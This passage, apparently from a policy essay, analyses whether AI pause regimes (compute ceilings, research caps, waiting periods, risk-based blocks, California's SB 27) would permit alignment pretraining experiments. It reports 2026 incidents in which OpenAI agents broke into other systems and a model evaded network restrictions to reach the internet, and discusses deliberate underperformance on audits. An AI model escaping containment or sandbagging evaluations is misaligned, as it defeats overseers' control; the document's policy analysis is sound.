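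That confidence depends on each company being able to see what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which each company's newest work stays hidden. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 in the same example, their formula implies that cooperation survives only while the lag is too short for a cheating company to raise its profits by more than about 84 per cent before its rival's response reaches the market. A promise to run an expensive safety experiment would be at least as hard to check as a promise to go slowly, which is another argument for audited compute reports.

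Faster safety progress also makes cooperation easier. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the limits to 0.1 and 0.2, which means much smaller dangers are enough to make the companies hold back. Useful alignment experiments might therefore encourage cooperation as well as make AI systems safer. But the model treats *g* as fixed, and nobody in it has to decide whether to pay for the research.

### The view from inside the companies

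In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company had helped shape the wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

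This is good evidence that people who see the decisions being made believe they face a collective problem. It is weaker evidence about alignment experiments, which are a far smaller sacrifice than slowing a whole company. The think tank IFP points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and makes a request that could cover many different policies. Companies can also benefit from a rule that binds their competitors, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who expect regulation mainly to protect the current leaders.

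Some insiders disagree. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the situation is already too dangerous to be a prisoner's dilemma and that one laboratory stopping would make it easier for others to stop. In the example above, his view is that *b* is bigger than *k* + *d*, or that the rival's choice depends on one's own.

Mowshowitz also quotes Drake Thomas, a signer at Anthropic, on the purposes of slower development. Thomas's list includes much better interpretability, independent audits, stronger ways to control models, automated alignment research and a better science of how AI behaviour develops. Only the last clearly requires new pretraining, and even then much of the work could start from saved copies.

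### Explanations other than competition

Some safety work benefits the developer enough to justify its cost. Filtering pretraining data is cheap and makes a model easier to defend in public, and removable modules would give a company something new to sell. A developer that gains enough from an experiment will run it even while racing competitors, and will probably keep the details private.

Cost is also a poor excuse for a large developer to skip moderate-sized experiments. Even with a prize of $1 trillion, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $71 million in chips and ground lost to competitors, or 0.7 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. The compute available to the company's safety teams that quarter was worth at most $440 million and could have covered up to 27 such runs. Much of it surely went to other work, but if the teams ran no such experiments, they must have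 preferred that other work.

They may have been short of staff. Anthropic earned roughly $14 million in revenue per employee as of May 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, ten employees would account for $35 million in revenue over three months, more than twice the price of the chips for the experiment. The company would lose less than that by moving ten particular researchers, but the comparison shows why a manager might guard staff time more closely than chip time.

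Or they may have lacked experiments worth running at that size. Tadepalli says research needs both ideas and compute, and each is useful only as far as the other allows, so without researchers there is "nothing worth running" on the chips. Most of the methods described earlier were still being tested in small models.

The best evidence on this would be a record of what safety teams asked for and what managers refused, but no developer publishes one. Accounts of OpenAI's superalignment team describe researchers asking for chips and not getting them. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute, which suggests that its teams may seldom ask for a large run. On the available evidence, premise 2 is plausible for experiments at frontier size, where the race adds hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost, and doubtful for those at a fiftieth of that size.

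## Kinds of pause, and which experiments each would allow

Premise 4 is that the rules of a pause would permit pretraining experiments on alignment. Some proposals for a pause would limit the size of a training run, some the share of compute that a company may spend on research, and some how it may use a new model. Others would block a model until its developer had met safety conditions.

Three experiments can serve as test cases:

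- a data experiment of 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of one of Tice and colleagues' models, which costs about $37,000
- an interpretable model of 10²⁵ FLOP, such as a large sparse network, which costs about $16 million
- a rerun of a frontier model with altered data, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs about $800 million

### Ceilings on the size of a run

A training ceiling bans runs that use more than a stated number of FLOP. The best-known call for a pause set its limit by ability rather than compute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer and easier to interpret, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

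Amodei now wants to slow the field down, but he considers the letter premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports his argument that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive people, so studying their alignment was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. If he is right, researchers would have learned little from experiments during a pause in 2023.

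The letter's limit would have allowed the first two test cases. A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary network of the same capability, so a sparse, interpretable model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. In 2023 the limit would even have allowed OpenAI to retrain GPT-4 on altered data, since the new model would probably have been no more powerful than the original. Today's frontier models are far more powerful than GPT-4, so the same wording would now rule out the third test case.

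Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a much stricter ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor them. The data experiment falls just inside the monitored range. The interpretable model would use ten times the compute limit, and the frontier rerun would use 500 times the limit.

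FLOP can be a very poor measure of danger. The draft would ban the interpretable model but permit an ordinary model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, even though the ordinary model is considerably more capable.

A fixed ceiling also weakens with time. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how better hardware and algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Regulators who wanted to hold models' abilities constant would have to keep lowering the ceiling as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall below the compute used in the data experiment after about five and a half years.

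To prevent this, the MIRI researchers' draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. An alignment experiment could break this rule even at a permitted size, because a study of training data or network design may reveal a more efficient way to train models.

Without such limits, a ceiling would let better methods accumulate unused. Lifland calls this a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause bursts of progress once regulators let training resume, or that other countries could steal the methods before then. It is the software counterpart of a compute overhang, the unused ability to train much larger models.

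Whether a ceiling allows a branch from a saved copy of a frontier model can also depend on which FLOP it counts. If it counts all the computation behind the resulting model, the branch is banned, just as a full rerun would be. If it counts only new training, a branch covering the last 1% of the run uses about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still five times the MIRI limit.

### Caps on research compute

A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress becomes self-reinforcing. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a longer-lasting regime in place. Candidates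 include the MIRI draft and the AI Futures Project's own international plan, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

A rough calculation shows what a year's delay implies. Suppose, as before, that the pace of research varies with the square root of compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64 per cent of its compute in capability research. Cutting that to 15 per cent would leave its pace at √(15 ÷ 64), or about 48 per cent of normal. If the explosion was *D* months away at full speed, then:

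delay = *D* × (1 ÷ 0.48 − 1) ≈ 1.07 × *D*

A one-year delay is therefore consistent with an explosion that would otherwise come about 11 months after the cap began, which is close to the group's own forecasts. In *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), one member's median date for AI that could fully automate AI research is May 2027, and the others' medians fall later that year. If the explosion would otherwise come later, the same cap would delay it for longer. The calculation ignores growth in compute, which would shorten the delay, and the loss of AI agents' labour, which would lengthen it.

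A cap doesn't forbid any particular run, so all three test cases could go ahead, but any that regulators count as capability research would have to fit within the 15 per cent.

### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and would let a government agency lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) use the term "freeze" for a related rule that would instead bar all models above a set level of capability from such work.

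The published estimates of the delay differ:

| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60 days | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14 days | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
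| 14 days | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

The first set comes from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the second from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of milestone. A waiting period slows every round of improvement, so later milestones are delayed more, and superintelligence comes after the other two.

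Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The figures are medians of very wide distributions. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which was developed from the one in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The similar results are therefore not independent confirmation.

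Gould and Bostock explain the modest delay by noting that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. A simple equation shows when that gap matters. Suppose that AI systems improve at a rate proportional to the ability of the systems doing the research, and that those systems are always *L* days old. If ability would grow at rate *r* without the wait, it grows with the wait at a lower rate *g*, where:

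*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

If ability doubles every 12 months without the rule, a 60-day wait stretches the doubling time to about 13.3 months. If ability doubles every 60 days, the same wait stretches it to about 94 days, and a nine-month wait to about 176 days. A waiting period therefore has little effect until progress is fast. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object to the rule.

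A cap, by contrast, adds most of its time while models are still relatively weak. This matters for premise 1, which depends on behaviour that appears only in very capable models. Much of the time from a cap could pass before researchers have such models to study, whereas more of the time from a waiting period would come afterwards.

The choice also depends on what is driving progress. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers get more done also has reason to buy them more compute. If Tadepalli is right, rules on research compute look better than they would under METR's estimate. elifland and romeo consider caps as good as or slightly better than waiting periods and freezes, and think a combination would work best.

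All three test cases are legal under a waiting period, because it restricts what a model may do after training. It could still limit the help researchers get from the newest models. Amodei's wording forbids only work that improves the capabilities of future frontier models, so a safety team could use the newest model to write pretraining text like the comments in Minder and colleagues' experiment. The AI Futures Project would also like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. Without those exemptions, the team would have to use an older model, which would usually be good enough for writing documents but might be worse at designing and running the experiment.

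### Blocks until a model is safe enough

The last kind of pause has no set length. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants governments to be able to block the training or use of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model.

The AI Futures Project has sketched a version with a number attached. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes a catastrophe in the coming month, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, a full-speed race takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and carries a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover. The rule would lower that to about 40 per cent by allowing each of three companies a risk of roughly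 1 per cent a month. Over 18 months, the three together would reach:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42 per cent

The group admits that this is an enormous risk to accept, and chose the limit with competition from China in mind. It also warns that companies would press assessors to report low risks, and that a government could use such a subjective test against a company it disliked. The group thought a risk limit was the best regime in principle, but Lifland now prefers compute caps to blocking individual models.

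How long a block would last depends on how quickly a developer can satisfy the assessors, so its length can't be compared in months with the other pauses. It is the only kind of pause that directly rewards a safer design. The group's example is companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Such a rule could favor the interpretable model, since a developer that understood its model better might get permission to continue sooner.

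A frontier rerun would need its own assessment. That might be quick if the altered data made the model safer and the original had already passed. But some of the most informative experiments make a model worse on purpose, as Tice and colleagues did when they added examples of AI behaving badly to its training data. Assessors would have good reason to refuse a frontier-sized version of that model, even though researchers cannot learn from small models whether post-training would still correct the behaviour at that size.

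### The test cases compared

The table applies each rule to the three experiments. It adds the AI Futures Project's strictest option, which reserves all compute for customers.

| Rule | Data experiment, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | Interpretable model, 10²⁵ FLOP | Frontier rerun, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute to customers | No | No | No |
| Nothing more powerful than GPT-4 (2023 letter) | Yes | Yes | No |
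| Ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | Yes, with monitoring, if the research itself is legal | No | No |
| Research compute cap of 15% | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it may use up much of the allowance |
| Waiting period | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block until safety conditions are met | Yes | Probably | Only after a risk assessment |

Premise 4 holds for the data experiment under every rule except a complete stop, with some doubt about the research limits in the MIRI draft. But researchers can already afford that experiment without a pause. The ceilings are the biggest problem for the argument. They would free the chips that now train the largest models, but they would also forbid experiments near frontier size, which are necessary according to premise 1. A treaty could make an exception for alignment research, but the parties would then have to trust one another with the kind of run they had agreed to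 ban.

### What counts as capability research

A cap's effect on an experiment depends on how regulators classify it. Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capability as capability research, even if the work also improves safety. Their main examples include experiments to improve algorithms and data, and generating or filtering data. Read literally, these examples cover most of the pretraining experiments described earlier. Tice and colleagues generated data, O'Brien and colleagues filtered it, and Gao and colleagues changed how the network learns.

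The same experiments look different when judged by their results, because none of them produced a better product. The changes to the data slightly lowered general ability, and the sparse networks performed far worse than ordinary ones.

An auditor, however, has to classify a run before anyone knows how it will turn out. Researchers also learn more from a run than the answer to their main question. A team that trains four models on different data to compare how often the models misbehave also finds out which data gives the best general scores, and developers make much the same comparison when they choose data for their products.

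Larsen and Dean acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give. They think the exact line matters little, as long as companies cannot get large capability gains from compute labelled as something else. They also describe the permitted research as having "minimal" side effects on capability, which is looser than their main test because it could allow an experiment with a small positive spillover that the main test would rule out.

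The difference is substantial for a large experiment. The table assumes a company that spends $10 billion on compute in a quarter, as Anthropic nearly did in the third quarter of 2026, and spreads each run over 90 days. It shows how much each experiment would delay the company's capability research if the experiment counts towards that research, again assuming that pace varies as the square root of compute.

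| Run | Share of capability compute, no cap (64% of the total) | Delay | Share of capability compute, 15% cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.25% | 2.7 hours | 1.1% | 12 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 12.5% | 5.8 days | 53% | 29 days |

Competitors under the same cap would also be moving at about half speed, so 29 days would be worth about 14 days of their normal progress. That is still more than twice the delay without a cap. A pause that classified the experiment as capability research would therefore raise its opportunity cost, contrary to premise 3. If the experiment counted as safety research, it would use none of the capability allowance.

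The broad definition that Westover and Sheffield prefer is reasonable for someone trying to slow progress, but it would hinder pretraining experiments the most. Probing a finished model is much easier to approve because it produces nothing a company could sell as its next model.

### Exemptions

The simplest exemption is by size. A pause could exempt every run below, say, 10²⁵ FLOP, which would allow the data experiment without anyone having to judge its purpose. But developers also do much of their capability research in small runs, as the K2 Team did when it chose its learning rate and data mix. If the threshold were high, that research could continue almost unchanged.

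Regulators could instead exempt any run whose finished model is no more capable than one the developer already has. All three test cases could qualify. The developer might still learn something that helped its next model, and it would have a reason to make the exempt model do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks to see what it can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

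The group prefers to make companies publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start with a small compulsory share, such as 5 per cent of compute, to limit the harm if companies spent all of it on capability research, and raise it to perhaps 25 per cent if the system worked. Companies would have to publish results and code by default, with approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask an independent auditor for more exceptions.

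The data experiment used an open design from the start, so it is well suited to publication, but a full report on the frontier rerun would expose trade secrets. The group recognises that a company might protect those secrets by using a less realistic model for its safety research. That would mean fewer of the experiments that only a frontier developer can run.

Its alternative seems more promising for those experiments. Auditors with full access would check that a run was for safety, estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its own products, and adjust the compulsory share accordingly. This would keep the recipe private but would rely on the auditors' judgement. Companies could also donate safety compute to outside non-profits, which have less reason to disguise capability research as safety work, though few of them would know how to do a frontier run.

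### Audits and relabelling

Every kind of pause short of shutting the chips off needs records of what the chips are doing. Lifland points out that a company could otherwise run a forbidden training job, or use a model during its waiting period, on chips the auditors did not know about. Auditors have to check that the known chips are doing what the company reports and that there are no hidden ones.

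In Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company would log each job's owner, chips and running time, plus the code and data for research jobs. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with short descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects. It would pick these at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen, and an outside auditor would verify the report.

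If mislabelled work takes up a fraction *f* of the compute outside the capability category, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions comes from it is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^30

If the abusive fraction is 10 per cent, the chance of detecting it in any one report is 96 per cent. If it is 1 per cent, the chance is 26 per cent per report, but over 99 per cent across a year of fortnightly reports if the abuse continues. The sampling is therefore good at detecting persistent abuse. A frontier rerun would be impossible to miss, since its $800 million cost would take up most of the quarterly safety research budget of a company of Anthropic's size in Larsen and Dean's example.

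Finding a project is easier than judging whether it is safety work, because the company writes the description and a data study for safety can look much like a data study for the next product. Larsen and Dean list misclassified capability work among the attacks that worry them most, and note that it can happen without any intent to deceive. A manager under a cap would naturally favour safety projects that also help the product, and describe them by their safety purpose.

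They consider their basic system too weak to withstand serious cheating, and propose further measures that they believe could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company with a 15 per cent cap might be using 21 per cent. Stricter auditors would reduce the error but would probably also reject more genuine experiments, and pretraining experiments are more likely to be rejected than most safety work.

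### California's SB 27

The proposal closest to becoming law combines a cap with a waiting period. California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. It is still a bill, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

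Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, give the most detailed account. From 1 April 2027, the bill would limit the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would apply to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the previous 12 months. Nearly all universities and charities fall far below these thresholds, so neither restriction would apply to their experiments.

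The waiting period would start from a developer's last change to the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. During it, the developer could keep training and testing the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic.

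The bill could also encourage safety research directly. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could require developers to devote a minimum amount of compute to safety. Developers would have to publish regular reports on how they divide their compute, monthly according to White. These rules wouldn't require a company to pretrain anything, since the company could meet a safety minimum with monitoring or with research on finished models.

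Lifland and colleagues criticise the bill on several grounds. Independent checks of the compute reports would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not do its own audits before then. Developers could choose how to count their operations, which would let them understate their research. They could also leave research to smaller companies that the bill does not cover, then obtain the results. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, and only the attorney general could bring a case.

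Their main objection is to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The cap and the waiting period cover only models above it, so a company could move its research to smaller models. They argue that algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model just below the threshold to outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period allows. They want legislators to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models.

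That loophole is the most useful part of the bill for alignment researchers at a large developer. It would exempt the data experiment from the cap, and also the interpretable model if its training used no more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The frontier rerun would presumably count towards the cap, since training does. Closing the loophole would bring the two smaller experiments under the cap as well, unless legislators wrote a separate exemption for safety training and found a way to enforce it.

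## The training delays of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI interrupted some of its training twice, and Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model. Their choices give some direct evidence on premises 3 and 5, because each company had to decide what its chips and staff would do instead.

### OpenAI's two interruptions

The first interruption followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and stopped training late that month for two weeks while it improved its security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, adds a second reason for slowing down: early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.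 Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, describes the pause as a response to that evidence. But the Astra results came on 7 August, after the pause began by Kahn's account, and Axios reports Altman saying that the July incident forced the pause.

OpenAI stopped only part of its training. It halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. Smaller training jobs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* states that the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later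 ones.

The second interruption came after an internal model got around network restrictions on 20 September and reached the internet. OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company also expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The halt lasted between six and eleven days, depending on how soon after the incident it began.

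Both interruptions mainly affected reinforcement learning. A model in pretraining takes no actions, so the danger that led OpenAI to stop is no reason to stop a pretraining experiment. But researchers have to run the finished model to find out what the pretraining did. During the September halt, Micah Carroll, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that all use of the company's most capable models had stopped, which would have delayed safety research on those models too.

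In September, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that escaped and planned a fresh run with additional alignment improvements, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This comes close to an alignment experiment. If OpenAI kept saved copies of the old model and changed nothing else, comparing the two runs could show whether the improvements worked. But it probably changed several things at once, including the security of the training environment. It is also unclear whether the fresh run repeats the pretraining or only the reinforcement learning.

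### Anthropic's postponement

Anthropic's delay is longer, and it is the only one of the three that clearly affects pretraining. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

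Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In recent months, it had already moved dozens from the same teams indefinitely, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing. Its trial 14-day waiting period does not apply to safety work.

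Smaller-scale research goes on during the delay. Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

### Six weeks or three days

Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the AI Futures Project's model slightly understates the effect. On that estimate, each day of postponement delays them by about an hour and a half. The group expects Anthropic's 14-day waiting period to cause a longer delay if the company maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress.

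The estimate is low because Anthropic has not stopped its research. While the run waits, researchers keep testing algorithms and data in small experiments, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Their main loss is the new model's help with their own work. Suppose the new model would speed up research by a fraction *u* and arrives *T* days late. The lost progress is worth *T* × *u* days of work at the old pace, and researchers make it up at the new pace, so:

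delay to later milestones = *T* × *u* ÷ (1 + *u*)

This is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows roughly what the group's estimate implies. If a run is 42 days late, a delay of two to three days implies that the new model would speed up research by about 5 to 8 per cent. If the model would double the pace of research, the delay would be 21 days.

Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because the gaps between developers are narrow. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

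The two estimates measure different things, and both could be right. Amodei is describing when the next model arrives, which matters to customers choosing between products. Lifland is estimating when much more capable systems arrive, and by then Anthropic will have made up most of the lost time. But if the postponed model itself turned out to have the dangerous capabilities, the delay would be closer to six weeks.

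In Gan's model of the race, with three equal developers and a $100 billion prize, falling 2.5 days behind costs a developer about $140 million, while falling six weeks behind costs about $2.3 billion.

A frontier rerun that ties up a developer's only large cluster and postpones its next model by 90 days would delay later milestones by only four to six days, if the delay in Lifland's estimate scales in proportion. The developer would still sell its next model three months late, which could cost it a great deal of revenue. On this estimate, that commercial loss is a stronger reason to refuse the experiment than falling behind in the race to the most powerful systems.

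### Where the staff and chips went

Anthropic's staff moves may slow its capability research more than the postponement does. If the people who moved made up 5 per cent of Anthropic's capability researchers, an illustrative figure, Greenblatt's model would put the company's research pace at 0.95^0.55, or about 97.2 per cent of its previous level. Anthropic would lose about a day of progress over the six weeks, but ten days over a full year.

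The moves also matter for premise 5 because some of these employees come from the pretraining team and so know how to run a large training job. But alignment is only one of the four areas they are joining, and Anthropic has not said how many people went to each. Securing model weights or building a misuse filter does not require pretraining anything.

The companies have disclosed less about their chips. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety, and the company says it has invested engineering work, time and computing resources in stronger safeguards. The one published figure, the 20 per cent overhead for monitoring, applies only to reinforcement learning and evaluation in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools, so monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total compute. According to OpenAI's *Securing our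 frontier model training environment*, the company also used a large amount of compute to have its strongest models attack its own training environment before it resumed in October.

All of these uses protect the company's own training. Neither company is known to have used its delay for a large pretraining experiment on alignment. They could have run one privately, and since they publish so little about their compute, the lack of an announcement is fairly weak evidence that they didn't.

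The delays were also too short for some experiments. The table shows roughly how many H800 chips a developer would need to finish one run within each delay, at 35 per cent utilisation.

| Run | September halt (11 days at most) | July pause (14 days) | Anthropic's delay (42 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data experiment, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 70 | 55 | 18 |
| Interpretable model, 10²⁵ FLOP | 30,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
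| Branch covering the last tenth of a frontier run | 150,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Full frontier rerun, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 400,000 |

Anthropic could not finish a full rerun in six weeks on the 186,000 chips of the example frontier run, but it could train the interpretable model and the branch at the same time and leave most of the cluster unused.

A pretraining experiment also takes time to prepare, because researchers have to choose the data, write the tests and check the design in small runs. OpenAI stopped suddenly and hoped to restart soon, so it could have used the time only for an experiment that was already prepared. Anthropic chose its delay in advance and had more time to plan, so its delay is the better test of whether a developer wants to run such experiments.

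### Praise and suspicion

Some commentators gave Anthropic credit for its other measures alongside the delay. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that moving a significant number of researchers to safety work is also costly. Investors did not seem to mind the announcement, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but the company had been listed for only eleven days and one day's price can move for many reasons.

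Lifland considers the essay a step in the right direction, but he wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of staying at the front and setting an example of responsible practice. He thinks the company's standards are still far too low and that racing to superintelligence encourages others to race.

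A second commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, doubted that the delay was real and asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic had released new models in September, October and November, so a gap between large runs would not be surprising. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a false statement this public.

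OpenAI's August announcement met similar doubts. According to 刘, some users wondered whether safety pauses would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders cannot tell the difference. OpenAI had reasons to want an excuse. Altman admitted that the company had fallen behind on pretraining (iPhone in Canada, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox*, 2026). Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and its revenue growth had disappointed some investors.

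But the security problems were real. In October, after OpenAI had strengthened its internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new vulnerabilities in them. A disappointing run might explain why OpenAI kept its largest job on hold in August, but not the sudden halt in September. The suspicion about Anthropic is harder to settle. Audited records of compute use, like those Lifland proposes, would show whether the company had reserved chips for a run in November and how it used them instead.

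### One company's delay and a general pause

These delays were one-sided, and a general pause would change the incentives. A developer that holds back a run while its rivals continue has a strong reason to put the freed chips into smaller capability research to avoid falling as far behind. A pause that bound every developer would remove some of this pressure. The lack of large alignment experiments during the 2026 delays is therefore weak evidence against premise 3, which concerns the cost of an experiment when competitors have to slow down too.

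A general pause did not seem imminent. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become.

The 2026 delays may also make a general pause look better for safety research than it would be. Both companies chose to stop, and wanted to fix particular weaknesses before continuing. They had a reason to move people and compute to safety, because that work would let them resume. A company that had to stop until a fixed date could not restart sooner by doing safety research, so it might prefer to serve more customers or prepare its next run.

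## Where compute, money and staff would go during a pause

A compulsory pause would leave developers with chips, cash and engineers they had planned to use on larger models. According to premise 3, alignment experiments would then cost developers less. According to premise 5, developers would choose to run these experiments and could still pay for them. Both premises depend on what else developers could do with the same resources.

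### Uses for the freed chips

A developer could use freed chips to serve customers, to do whatever capability research the rules still permit, to do safety research or to run filters against misuse. It could also switch them off. Larsen and Dean illustrate how the division might change under a research compute cap:

| Use | Before the cap | Under the cap | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | −45 |
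| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | +32 |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Non-capability research, including safety | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 0 |

The columns leave out another 1 or 2 per cent for customer use that the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean count this share towards capability.

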